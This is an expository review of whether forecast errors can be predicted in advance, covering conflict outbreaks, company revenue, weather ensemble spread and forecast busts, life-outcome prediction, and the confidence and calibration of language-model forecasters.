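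The type of event can matter in a similar way. Tetlock's specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on border changes. Poast's *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* suggests that this is because judging a country's nuclear programme takes technical knowledge that a well-informed newspaper reader lacks, so nonspecialists overestimate how easy it is to build a bomb. A border dispute is easier for outsiders to follow. If so, how technical a subject is would predict where experts are worth paying, even when the questions are easy on average, as they were on these two topics, where forecasters classified more than 90% of cases correctly. But two topics are too few to test the explanation, since nuclear programmes and borders differ in many other ways.

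### Outbreaks of armed conflict

A country that has had fighting recently will probably have more, so a model that uses only recent violence can forecast most countries fairly well. It is much less useful for prevention, because it cannot identify which peaceful country is about to have a conflict. Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, call predicting these new outbreaks the "hard problem". They are hard to predict because the baseline risk in previously peaceful countries is low.

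Outbreaks of fighting in peaceful countries look easy to forecast under the Brier score, as other rare events do. If a peaceful country has a 1% chance of an outbreak, the irreducible error is 0.0099, compared with 0.09 for a country at war that has a 90% chance of more fighting.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 such peaceful cases have outbreaks. A forecaster who gives every case a 1% chance gets an average Brier score of 0.0099 and provides no warning. A better forecaster gives a 10% chance to 50 cases, five of which have outbreaks, and about 0.5% to the other 950. The average Brier score improves only to 0.0095, but a government now has a list of 50 places to watch that includes half of the outbreaks.

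An error-prediction model does not make such a list easier to produce. When the probability of an outbreak is below 50%, a higher probability means a larger irreducible error, so identifying the peaceful countries with the largest expected errors is nearly the same task as identifying those most likely to have an outbreak.

Mueller and Rauh looked for more informative public data in the news. They summarized about four million newspaper articles with a topic model, which sorts text into subjects. They then gave the topics and each country's conflict history to a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They found that they could forecast the hard cases, even with few outbreaks to learn from.

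This is partly because the trees tended to split countries by conflict history first and consider news topics afterwards, so the same topic could affect the forecast differently depending on whether a country had seen recent fighting. Several topics lowered the predicted risk of an outbreak, and these mattered more when the model was forecasting the hard cases. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* also feeds the estimated risks into a model of a policymaker deciding how many interventions to make. Judging forecasts by the decisions they improve makes sense here because the Brier score barely reflects the gain.

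Other work also suggests that no single feature works for every country. *Forecasting Change in Conflict Fatalities with Dynamic Elastic Net* (2022) fits separate models to individual countries, using a type of regression that drops weak predictors. Past violence was a key predictor in some groups of countries, including the one with Burkina Faso. In Mauritania, the model relied only on structural factors, such as economic and social conditions. These results fit the idea that data on past violence help mainly in countries with a history of it, although they are evidence about which data were informative, not about how large the errors were.

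### Models that predict another model's errors

*Selection of future events from a time series* (Konovalov, 2002) describes an early error-prediction model, built to sort the events in a single series by how predictable they were. One neural network forecast the next value from two earlier values, and a second used the same two values to predict the size of the first network's error. The model labeled an event "more predictable" if its predicted error was below the median error in the training data, and "less predictable" otherwise. In each test, the networks were trained on 200 points and used to sort the next 100.

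Konovalov first tried this on three artificial series in which the right answer was known. In one, the next value was fairly predictable after certain pairs of values and random after the others. Another switched at random between a chaotic but predictable process and pure noise. The third was a control in which every event was equally predictable, so events could not be sorted by difficulty. Konovalov then used a real series, the monthly change in the Dow Jones Industrial Average between 1900 and 2000. The table shows errors as a fraction of each test series' standard deviation, averaged over ten tests.

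| Series | "More predictable" group | "Less predictable" group |
|---|---|---|
| Some events predictable | 0.88 | 1.01 |
| Chaos mixed with noise | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All equally predictable | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Dow Jones | 0.89 | 1.06 |

The method found differences where they existed and none in the control. In the first series, 73% of the events in the "more predictable" group were of the predictable kind, compared with 5% in the other group. The sorting was much less precise on the Dow Jones, where the correlation between predicted and actual errors averaged only 0.13, although the two groups still differed in average error.

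The sorting also seemed to identify where the forecasts were worth using. The network's errors were 7% smaller than those of a no-change forecast in the "more predictable" group and 1% larger in the other. The network predicted the direction of change correctly 66% of the time in the first group and 53% in the second.

Two features of the data make the network's advantage over a no-change forecast less impressive. The index rose in 58.6% of months, so a forecaster who always predicted a rise would also have done better than chance. The data were also monthly averages of daily prices, and averaging makes successive monthly changes correlate at about 0.25 even when daily prices follow a random walk. A forecaster could use that correlation alone to beat a no-change forecast by about 3%, and the network beat it by 4% overall. These effects don't obviously explain why the network did better in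 one group than the other, but a baseline that accounted for both the frequent rises and the correlation would have been a fairer test.

The second network also learned from the first one's errors on the data the first was trained on. A network usually does better on data it has already seen, so these errors are a poor guide to its errors on new data. It would be safer to train the first network on one period, record its errors in the next, and train the second network on those errors. More training data helped. With 300 training points instead of 200, the sorting of the Dow Jones succeeded on every measure in all nine tests.

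A much larger study applies the same idea to companies. Kim, McCarthy and Lee (2026), in *Forecasting Revenue with Its Customer-Base Drivers*, used the card transactions of about 2.3 million Americans to forecast sales at 966 companies from April 2019 to February 2020. Their neural network, CBMT, jointly forecasts new customers, repeat orders and average order value. They then trained an error-prediction model on 21 features of each company from before the test period, and divided the companies into three equal bands by predicted error.

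The table compares CBMT with the best of three rival models, an LSTM (a type of neural network). The errors are for forecasts of weekly sales to groups of customers who joined in the same week. They are percentages of the average of the forecast and the actual value, so they can exceed 100%.

| Predicted difficulty | Predicted error | CBMT's error | LSTM's error | Companies on which CBMT was best of four |
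|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29.8 | 28.8 | 37.2 | 293 of 322 |
| Medium | 50.7 | 49.4 | 56.5 | 251 of 322 |
| High | 80.8 | 83.5 | 89.6 | 190 of 322 |

The predicted errors were close to the actual ones in every band. Two features accounted for most of the error-prediction model's success. Companies with more orders were easier to forecast, and companies whose sales varied more from week to week were harder. The rivals' errors rose along with CBMT's, so the bands identified companies that were hard for all four models to forecast. Results were more mixed for other models and quantities, with the features explaining anywhere from almost none to 63% of the variation in errors.

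CBMT's advantage over the LSTM shrank from 22% in the easiest band to 7% in the hardest. A manager who ignored CBMT's forecasts for the hardest third of companies would therefore lose forecasts that were still better, on average, than the alternatives tested. Kim and colleagues recommend using the score to decide where to update forecasts more often or plan more cautiously, rather than to discard forecasts. The comparison did not include a simple baseline such as last year's sales, so it cannot show where CBMT was worth building.

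The score was also not fully available in advance. All 21 features came from before April 2019, but the error-prediction model was trained on other companies' errors from the test period, so a manager in March 2019 could not have built it. Anything that affected many companies at once in 2019 would also have affected both the training and the test cases. Training on errors from an earlier year would be a stricter test. The relationship between volatility and error would probably still hold, but the predicted errors might not match the actual ones as closely.

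Kim and colleagues also tried to predict where their model, CBMT, would do worse than an alternative. For 718 companies, CBMT forecast total sales better than three separate forecasts of the components of sales, and for the other 248 it did worse. Always using CBMT gave an average error of 15.48. Choosing the better method for each company after the fact would have reduced it to 14.79. They trained three rules on earlier data to choose between the methods, but none improved on always using CBMT. Of the 290 companies held back for testing, each rule switched fewer than one to the separate forecasts on average.

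The rules failed even though one signal was related to CBMT's advantage. Joint forecasting was more likely to help when a company's new customers, repeat orders and order values had moved together more strongly in the past. CBMT's success rate was 8.4 percentage points higher in the top third of companies on this measure than in the bottom third. But CBMT gave the better forecast for 74% of companies overall and for most companies in every third, so the signal was too weak to change which forecast to choose.

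### How low could the error go?

An error-prediction model estimates how badly an existing forecast will do. Another approach is to estimate the smallest error that any forecast could have. Feng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Ranking*, propose such a lower bound for time series. They take one stretch of a series as the history and the next stretch as the future, and break both into cycles of different frequencies. At each frequency f, a quantity called squared coherence, γ²(f), measures how much of the future's movement is a linear function of the history's. It runs from 0 for none of it to 1 for all of it. If S(f) is the future's variance at that frequency, the bound is

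(ȳ − x̄)² + Σ S(f)[1 − γ²(f)],

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the history and the future.

Suppose a household's electricity use has a variance of 1, of which 0.8 comes from a daily cycle with a squared coherence of 0.9 and 0.2 from irregular movements with a squared coherence of 0. The unexplained variance is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.28. If average use also shifts by 0.5 between the two stretches, this adds 0.5² = 0.25, and the bound is 0.53.

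Feng and colleagues compared the bound with the squared errors of five forecasting models on data such as electricity use, weather and road traffic. The correlation between the bound and the errors across test cases was typically 0.8 or higher. On one electricity dataset, the bound's correlation with a simple linear model's errors was between 0.86 and 0.91. Three older entropy-based measures of predictability, which describe how irregular a series is, had correlations between −0.01 and 0.25.

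However, nobody can compute this bound before the outcome, because the formula uses the future values. Using them also makes part of the bound's correlation with model error automatic. The terms S(f) add up to the variance of the future values, and the first term is how far their average moved. If electricity use suddenly jumps, the bound and every model's error both rise, even if the history contained no sign of the jump.

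The bound is also not a strict limit. On the traffic data, at the shortest horizon, the five models' errors averaged 0.517, below the bound's average of 0.803. The bound considers only linear relationships between two stretches of one series, and a model can also learn from the rest of the data. Feng and colleagues therefore use it as a reference point for comparing models. On one dataset where several models had almost the same average error, they used it to show that a more complex network did better on the less predictable cases, while a linear model was competitive or better on the more predictable ones.

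A forecaster could get an advance score by computing the bound on the two most recent stretches of data and assuming the next stretch will be similar. But the same study found that predictability within a series can change considerably over time, so a score from last month might be out of date.

### Missing data or chance?

A case may be hard to forecast because forecasters lack data or because the outcome depends on events that haven't happened yet. The Fragile Families Challenge can help distinguish these explanations because it gave forecasters so much data. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for 4,242 American families when their children were 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had nearly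 13,000 variables, collected between the child's birth and age 9.

The best models explained only about 20% of the variance in grades and material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. A model that explains 20% of the variance has a typical error about 11% smaller than the error from always predicting the average. A simple regression on four variables did almost as well as the best models.

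For each outcome, the size of an error depended much more on the family than on the method a team had used. This could happen even if no family was inherently hard to predict. If every team predicts a grade average of about 3 for nearly everyone, they will all be far off for a student who ends up with a 1. Such shared errors can be used to identify unusual outcomes only after the fact, so they do not show that anyone could have picked out these families beforehand.

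For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They concluded that some of the error came from things the survey had not measured or had measured imperfectly, and some from events after the last round of data. A parent's death when a child is 12, for example, cannot appear in a survey at age 9. They attributed other error to the models themselves, which had to learn from a limited number of families.

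Better surveys would reduce some of this error, but adding questions can introduce other errors. The teams had outcomes for only about 2,000 families to learn from, and each extra variable increases the chance that a model fits a coincidence rather than a real pattern.

The interviews cannot show how much of the error was due to chance. Once people know that a child got poor grades, they can usually find an explanation, but the same circumstances may be present in families whose children did well. To test an explanation, researchers would have to record the circumstance for a new group of children before their grades were known, then check whether using it made the forecasts more accurate.

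## Can weather services tell in advance when a forecast will fail?

Weather services can estimate the average size of their forecast errors well in advance, but they are much worse at predicting which individual forecasts will fail. The major services have estimated the uncertainty of each forecast since the early 1990s. Weather services are well placed to study failures because they forecast the same quantities every day, learn the outcomes soon afterwards, and can rerun an old forecast to see what would have changed it.

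### How an ensemble forecast works

A weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and calculates how it will change. The estimate always contains small errors, because observations are imperfect and leave gaps. The atmosphere is chaotic, so these errors can grow until the forecast is useless. To make an ensemble forecast, a weather service runs the model many times from slightly different starting states, all consistent with the observations. Many services also vary the model between runs, because its equations only approximate small-scale processes such as cloud formation. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes one run from its best estimate and 50 from altered versions of it.

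The spread of the runs can then serve as a difficulty score. *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts* (Scher and Messori, 2020) describes the simplest reading, in which a wider spread means a less certain forecast. Spread resembles disagreement among human forecasters, except that a weather service can choose the starting states to represent the uncertainty in its observations.

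Kalnay and Dalcher (1987), in *Forecasting forecast skill*, showed that agreement between forecasts could predict their accuracy. They compared forecasts that started from five estimates of the atmosphere's state, based on different observing systems. Agreement was a very good guide to accuracy within individual regions but a poor one for the Northern Hemisphere as a whole, where good forecasts in some regions offset bad ones in others. The test covered only one month, although accuracy varied widely in every region during it.

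### Comparing spread with error

Suppose an ensemble has M runs. For forecast k, let x_mk be the value from run m, x̄_k the average of the runs and y_k the outcome. The variance of the runs is

s_k² = [1/(M − 1)] Σ (x_mk − x̄_k)².

Over K forecasts, the overall spread and error are

spread = √[(1/K) Σ s_k²] and error = √[(1/K) Σ (y_k − x̄_k)²],

and the spread–skill ratio is

√[(M + 1)/M] × spread / error.

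*GenCast* (2023), which introduced an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, uses this version of the ratio. The first factor corrects for the size of the ensemble. In a perfect ensemble, the outcome behaves like one more run. If the outcome and the M runs are independent draws with variance σ², the expected squared error of the ensemble average is σ² from the outcome plus σ²/M from the average itself. This adds up to σ²(M + 1)/M, slightly more than the variance of the runs. The correction raises the ratio by about 5% for an ensemble of 10 runs and 1% for one of 50.

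A ratio below 1 usually means the runs are too close together on average, so the ensemble is overconfident, while a ratio above 1 means they are too far apart.

### Why a perfect ensemble still misses some bad days

Spread predicts only the average size of the error, as in Reia and Fontanari's simulations of ideal economists, but each day has only one outcome, and its error may be far from that average. Suppose temperature errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 degree on calm days and 2 degrees on unsettled ones, and the spread of a very large ensemble matches both figures exactly. If we pick one day of each kind, the calm day will have the larger error about 30% of the time. With equal numbers of each kind of day, the correlation between the spread and the size of the error is only 0.39. With normally distributed errors, this correlation cannot exceed 0.80, however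 much the spread varies.

A better test is to group days by spread and compare the average error in each group with the average spread. *Predicting the forecast skill for the European region* (Mockert, 2022) cites a study by Ferranti and colleagues that did this for ECMWF's ten-day forecasts over Europe and found a good match between spread and error.

Even this test can make a good ensemble look bad if the ensemble is small. Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, simulated 200,000 forecasts in which the runs and the outcome always came from the same distribution. In such forecasts, the expected squared error rises one for one with each day's true variance. It rose more slowly with the variance calculated from a limited number of runs. Some days had a wide spread only because a few runs happened to be extreme, and errors on those days were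 smaller than the spread implied.

Under these settings, if the true variance differs moderately from day to day, the slope should be about 0.24 with 11 runs, 0.61 with 51 and 0.89 with 250. A weather service that found a slope of 0.24 might conclude that its ensemble was a poor guide to which days are hard to forecast, when it only needed more runs.

### Why a ratio near one is not enough

*FourCastNet 3* (2025), which describes another AI weather model, treats ratios close to 1 as a sign of good calibration. But the ratio uses averages over all the forecasts, so an ensemble can have a ratio near 1 without distinguishing days that are easy to forecast from days that are hard. In the temperature example, a very large ensemble with a spread of 1.58 degrees every day would have a ratio of 1. So would one with a spread of 2 degrees on calm days and 1 degree on unsettled ones, which is the reverse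 of what it should be.

*Xaurora* (2026) therefore also reports a test that groups locations by how wide their spread is compared with the rest of the same forecast. Multiplying every spread by the same number can correct the overall ratio but not the slope across these groups. Correcting the slope requires a spread that changes with the weather.

Separate faults in an ensemble can also cancel out. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, show that the expected gap between the corrected average variance of the runs and the mean squared error is

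−(Δμ)² + Δσ² − 2ΔΣ.

Here Δμ is the average bias, Δσ² is how much more a single run varies over time than the real weather does, and ΔΣ is the covariance between runs minus the covariance between the runs and the real weather. All three are zero for a reliable ensemble, but the gap can be zero even when these terms are not. For example, if forecasts are 0.3 units too low on average, the bias adds 0.09 to the squared error. If the variance of the runs is also 0.09 too high, that adds the same amount to the spread, and the gap remains zero.

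In one of Dirkson and Buehner's simulations, the variance of each run over time was four times that of the real weather. The excess variance of 3 exactly offset a covariance excess of 1.5, so the spread matched the error. But the outcome was on average only about half as far from normal as the ensemble forecast, which predicted extreme events much too often. Errors were therefore larger on days with extreme forecasts, although the spread was no wider. Dirkson and Buehner argue that similar faults are plausible in real ensembles, and that tuning a model only to match spread and error could make its forecasts worse.

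Spread can also track error closely and still be of little use. If the typical error varies only between 1.9 and 2.1 degrees, knowing which days are worse hardly changes the forecast. Jewson's *Probabilistic forecasts of temperature* found something similar in a year of ECMWF forecasts for London Heathrow, made no later than 2003. The spread varied little compared with the day-to-day changes in expected temperature, and using it barely improved the probability forecasts. Jewson notes that the spread might matter more to someone interested only in extreme temperatures.

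### Forecast busts

Occasionally a forecast fails badly over a whole continent, which meteorologists call a forecast bust. Rodwell, Magnusson and colleagues (2013), in *Characteristics of Occasional Poor Medium-Range Weather Forecasts for Europe*, studied busts in ECMWF's six-day forecasts. They used the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly half its value at sea level. A map of these heights shows the large ridges and troughs that steer the weather. A forecast counts as a bust if it meets two conditions over Europe on day 6:

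- its anomaly correlation, which compares the forecast and observed departures from normal across the map, is below 40%
- its typical error, the root mean squared error, is above 60 metres.

By this definition, busts fell from about 70 a year in 1990 to about five in 2011.

Forecast busts over Europe often begin in North America. Rodwell and colleagues found that the starting conditions for these forecasts typically included a trough of low pressure over the Rocky Mountains, with air to its east that had plenty of energy for thunderstorms. This happens mostly in spring. Large clusters of storms form in the unstable air and slow the trough, but they depend on processes too small for the model to represent directly. The storm clouds also make observations scarcer and less useful. Errors from this region can travel along the jet stream to Europe. Busts there typically end with high pressure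 over the north and low pressure over the Mediterranean.

A pattern that often precedes busts may also precede many good forecasts, so Rodwell and colleagues also selected forecasts by their starting pattern. The errors six days later were larger than usual. The ensemble spread gave some warning, but it was only "somewhat enhanced".

### Predicting errors with machine learning

An ensemble takes a lot of computing, so researchers have tried to predict a forecast's error directly from the starting conditions. Scher and Messori (2018) trained a neural network on past forecasts to do this. It predicted uncertainty less well than an ensemble, but better than other methods that avoid running a weather model. They thought its main limitation was the small number of past forecasts available for training.

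Mockert tested whether neural networks could improve on spread by combining it with other information, such as the state of El Niño and the strength of the winds around the Arctic. Three networks predicted whether ECMWF's six-day forecasts for Europe would be good, normal or bad, based on how their errors compared with those of past forecasts at the same time of year. Mockert trained the networks on data from 1997 to 2012 and tested them on 328 winter forecasts from 2013 to 2016. The table shows how often each method chose the right category.

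| Method | All forecasts | Its 10% most confident predictions | All forecasts, without using spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 47.9% | 53.1% | 38.4% |
| Network using recent days | 46.0% | 68.8% | 34.8% |
| Network using weather maps | 44.5% | 62.5% | 40.9% |
| Spread alone | 43.0% | – | – |
| Past frequencies | 36.3% | 31.2% | – |

The networks learned mostly from the spread. Without it, they did about as well as always answering "good", which would have been right 39.6% of the time because the test winters happened to have many good forecasts. With it, the best network was only 4.9 percentage points more accurate than spread alone. Each accuracy figure for all forecasts has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so this is weak evidence of an improvement.

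The results for the most confident predictions look more impressive, but each is based on only about 32 forecasts. Mockert also gave every prediction from spread alone the same confidence, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate those predictions are in their own best cases. Earlier research found that spread is most informative when it is unusually wide or narrow, and keeping only those days might have produced a similar gain. On the other hand, Mockert calculated spread from only 11 runs, and a larger ensemble should provide a better signal.

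Hauser, Parsons and colleagues (2024), in *'Forecast busts' over Europe in ERA5 reforecasts*, used a neural network to sort six-day forecasts into five classes of accuracy from maps of the starting conditions alone. In preliminary results on 6,575 forecasts, the network put 29% in the right class and 65% in the right class or a neighbouring one. If the classes were about equal in size, random guessing would score 20% on the first measure, and always choosing the middle class would score 60% on the second. The network did best on very good and very bad forecasts, so the maps contained a little useful information.

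The choice of error measure can reverse which forecasts count as hard. When Mockert trained the networks on whole years, they learned mainly that errors are larger in winter than in summer. But Hauser and colleagues, who used anomaly correlation, found that the worst forecasts for Europe were most common from June to October and the best in the cold season.

Winter forecasts can have larger errors than summer forecasts and still be more informative, because winter weather usually departs further from normal. Suppose the 500-hectopascal height typically differs from normal by 150 metres in winter and 60 metres in summer, and the typical forecast error is 60 metres in winter and 40 metres in summer. The winter error is 60% smaller than the error from assuming normal weather, while the summer error is only a third smaller. A model trained to predict errors in metres would therefore predict larger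 errors in winter, and people using it would trust winter forecasts less, even though those forecasts improve more on assuming normal weather for the season.

Mârza, Domeisen and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling the sources of subseasonal predictability with machine learning*, predicted errors much further ahead. They used gradient boosting, which builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the mistakes of the earlier ones. Their model used the starting pressure patterns, sea temperatures and winds to predict the error of ECMWF forecasts of the 500-hectopascal height over Europe up to 46 days ahead. They tested it on hindcasts, which are forecasts made for past dates. They measured error with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold for a quantity.

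Mârza and colleagues' conference abstract describes a model that predicts the size of a forecast's error. The model outperformed the average error for the same date and number of days ahead, out to the seventh week, the end of the 46-day forecast. This baseline is stronger than a single average for all forecasts because it already includes the difference between summer and winter. Apart from the date and the number of days ahead, the most useful predictor was the strength of the stratospheric polar vortex, a ring of strong winds that circles the Arctic in winter. The abstract does not give the size of the improvement or compare the model with ensemble spread. Predicting the size of the error also does not show whether a forecast five weeks ahead is any better than the historical average.

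### Poor starting data or an intrinsic limit?

Some busts happen because the starting data are poor, and better observations could prevent them. Others may come from an intrinsic limit, where even tiny errors grow so fast that no realistic improvement would help. Hauser and colleagues found that busts became less common from 1979 to 2023 in forecasts that all came from the same version of the ECMWF model. Since the model didn't change, the decline was probably due to better observations.

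In *Flow-dependence of the intrinsic predictability limit and its relevance to forecast busts*, Craig (2026) tested both explanations on a single bust. In late August 2023, five leading physical models and five AI models all made poor seven-day forecasts for Europe. Tropical storm Franklin was moving north across the Atlantic at the time, and its effect on the jet stream may have helped set up the pressure pattern behind severe floods in Greece and northern Africa.

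Craig reran the ECMWF model from nine starting times, 12 hours apart, with 50 runs each. In one set of runs, the differences in starting conditions matched the real uncertainty in the data. Craig then shrank those differences to 50%, 20% and 0.1%. The smallest differences should have produced a much narrower spread a week later if the starting data were limiting the forecast, but about the same spread as the full-size differences if the forecast had reached an intrinsic limit.

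For three of the nine starting times, cutting the starting differences to 0.1% left the spread after about seven days nearly the same, so better data would have improved these forecasts little. For the other six, smaller starting differences still reduced the spread. In average conditions, the intrinsic limit of forecasting is about four to five days beyond what current forecasts achieve.

In the runs that Craig examined from midnight on 28 August, the weather over Europe depended on whether Franklin moved ahead of a trough high in the atmosphere. If it did, the jet stream tilted to the north-east and high pressure strengthened over eastern Europe; otherwise, the jet stream stayed closer to a west–east line. Tiny differences at the start were enough to decide which happened.

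Runs that started 12 hours later did not split in this way. Their forecast track for the storm was too far south, so they all missed the point where the two outcomes diverged, and this shared error made them agree more closely. The limit appeared again in runs that started another 12 hours later. Craig concludes that it may be impossible to determine the intrinsic limit for such a storm, since two starting states that fit the observations equally well can lead to very different answers. This is only one storm in one model, but a weather service would face the same problem if it tried to use this experiment as a warning.

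### Do different models fail on the same days?

*Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares the number of busts in daily forecasts from ECMWF's physical model, its AI model and a hybrid from June 2024 to February 2026. The hybrid steers the physical model towards an AI forecast on scales above about 2,000 kilometres. The paper counts any six-day forecast with an anomaly correlation below 40% as a bust, without the 60-metre condition.

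| Region | Physical model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 6 | 3 |
| North America | 14 | 9 |
| East Asia | 12 | 5 |

The AI model had slightly fewer busts than the hybrid. The counts are small, and they overstate the number of independent failures because forecasts made a day apart share much of the same weather. But the hybrid did better than the physical model in all three regions, which is reasonable evidence that some of the physical model's busts could have been avoided with the data available at the time.

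The hybrid and the AI model did not always fail on the same dates, so a bust in one model doesn't prove that no model could have forecast the weather. Nor does another model's success prove that the bust was avoidable. If tiny differences decide between two outcomes, as they did with Franklin, one model may forecast the right one by luck. The gap between the models may also be small, since a forecast can count as a bust at 39% but not at 41%.

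Forecast failures overlap between models far more than they would by chance. *Physics-inspired adaptions to low-parameter neural network weather forecasts systems* (2020) compared the worst 5% of three-day Northern Hemisphere forecasts from each of five networks that had the same design but were trained separately. About 20% of the dates were shared by all five networks, and about half by at least three. Some starting conditions were evidently hard for all of them, though networks with the same design may also share weaknesses that a different model would not have.

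A service could run a second model and trust a forecast less when the two disagree. This warning would miss busts like the one in August 2023 if both models made the same mistake, and it would not show which model to believe when they differ. It would also produce many false alarms because busts are rare. The physical model's six European busts were about 1% of its forecasts. Suppose a warning catches half of all busts and wrongly flags 5% of the other forecasts. In 1,000 forecasts with ten busts, it would catch five and raise about 50 false alarms, so only about 9% of the flagged forecasts would be busts.

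## Do language models know which future events they will misjudge?

A language model's confidence gives some indication of which of its forecasts will be wrong. It is much less clear that confidence, or any other signal, indicates when a model will forecast better than a prediction market or a crowd of human forecasters.

Language models are in some ways easier to study than people, because researchers can ask a model the same question many times and compare dozens of models on the same events.

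### Four signals

The simplest signal is the model's confidence in its answer. A researcher can ask the model how sure it is, or calculate its confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the answer's words.

If the model gives a probability for the event, the distance of that probability from 50% is a second signal. If the model is calibrated, the expected Brier score is 0.24 for its 60% forecasts and 0.0475 for its 95% forecasts. If events that it puts at 95% happen only 80% of the time, the expected score for those forecasts rises to 0.1825, which is still below 0.24 but almost four times what it would be if the model were calibrated.

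Variation between repeated runs is a third possible sign that a model will misjudge an event. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) lists three reasons why runs differ. The model chooses its words partly at random, its searches can return different articles, and the computing isn't perfectly repeatable. Some of the variation is therefore unrelated to how uncertain the event is.

The fourth signal needs several systems. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with Open Worlds*, average the systems' forecasts and calculate the entropy of the result, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. For a question with K possible outcomes, let p̄_k be the average probability of outcome k. The entropy is then

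U = −(1/ln K) Σ p̄_k ln p̄_k.

Dividing by ln K gives every question a score between 0 and 1, where 0 means the average forecast gives one outcome all the probability and 1 means it gives every outcome the same probability. Chen and colleagues measure disagreement separately. For each outcome, they take the variance of the systems' probabilities, then add these variances and divide the sum by 1 − 1/K. The table shows both measures for three systems forecasting a yes-or-no question.

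| Forecasts of "yes" | Average | Entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 95%, 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0 |
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 95%, 50%, 5% | 50% | 1 | 0.54 |

The last two rows have the same entropy for different reasons. Three forecasts of 50% may all be right, as they would be for a fair coin. Forecasts of 95% and 5% can't both be close to the true probability, so at least one of the systems that made them has a large excess error that better research might remove.

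### How informative is a model's confidence?

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, collected 2,256 resolved questions from Metaculus and tested 13 small models, the oldest being GPT-2, from 2019. They found no consistent link between how often a model was right and the size of its confidence error. On yes-or-no questions, for example, the larger GPT-2 model was right 67% of the time, with a confidence error of 0.45, while OLMo-7B-Instruct was right 65% of the time, with an error of 0.38.

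These figures are weak evidence of whether a model can pick out its own mistakes. They compare models rather than questions, and the two models in the example weren't tested on the same questions. Yuan and colleagues also measured confidence error in an unusual way, by comparing a model's confidence with a target calculated from the probability that Metaculus forecasters had given to the actual outcome. Their formula turns a probability of 100% into a target of 0.73, so a model that was certain and right would still have an error of 0.07 when the forecasters had been certain too.

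Newer work shows that calibration is easier to improve than discrimination. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, comparing five scoring rules as rewards for good probabilities, and tested it on 965 others. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 11.0 percentage points to as little as 4.3. Discrimination rose only from 0.725 to 0.751 at best, where 1 is perfect. The training mostly taught the model how often to expect events like these, and less about which ones would happen.

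A well-calibrated model can also be the least accurate. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues compared four models that searched a frozen collection of web pages before forecasting. Grok 4.20 had the smallest calibration error but the worst Brier score, 0.165, compared with 0.131 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Chen and colleagues tested whether confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. They combined four language models with several search and planning programs to make 23 systems, and asked these systems about events that would be settled the next day. A system's confidence was the probability it gave to the outcome it thought most likely. They then calculated the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. This chance ranged from 71% to 81%, compared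 with the 50% expected if confidence contained no information.

The systems that were right most often weren't the best at assigning higher confidence to their right answers than to their wrong ones. One that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 73.8% of the questions, more than any other, but when one of its right answers was compared with one of its wrong answers, the right one had the higher confidence only 72.5% of the time. Another, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, was right on 70.3% of the questions, and its right answers had the higher confidence in 81.2% of these comparisons. Someone who wanted to keep only the forecasts a system was most confident in might do better with the second, even though it makes more mistakes overall.

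Part of this ability may not require insight into the events, because some questions probably had more possible outcomes than others, as in the Good Judgment Project. Chen and colleagues did not compare the systems with a simple baseline, which might also have ranked the questions fairly well.

The 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics was almost impossible for language models to predict. Before the announcement, Chen and colleagues collected forecasts from nine AI systems and the prediction market Kalshi. Francis Halzen won, and only one system had listed him, at about 1%. The score was the sum of the squared errors for every candidate. A forecaster who listed nobody would have scored 1, and all ten did worse than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 came closest, at 1.064, because it gave a 71% chance that the winner would be someone it hadn't named. OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro gave that outcome 41% and its favourite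 28%, and scored 1.317.

Listing nobody scored better on this prize because an outsider won, but that doesn't mean the systems should have listed nobody. If a physicist has a 14% chance of winning, a forecast of 14% has an expected squared error of 0.120, compared with 0.140 for leaving that person out. Fable 5.1's forecast sensibly left a higher probability for an outsider than GPT-6 Pro's, but a single prize isn't enough evidence to show that 71% was a better estimate than 41%.

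### Topic, news and memory

A question's topic is known before anyone forecasts it, so it would make a convenient difficulty score. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested this on 150 questions from the first seven months of 2025, 25 on each of six topics. Four models answered every question twice, first from the question alone and then with up to ten news extracts from before the question was created. The table shows accuracy averaged across the four models.

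| Topic | Right without news | Right with news |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |

News improved the models' forecasts on sports and finance but worsened them on entertainment and technology. Overall, the models were right 64% of the time without news and 62% with it.

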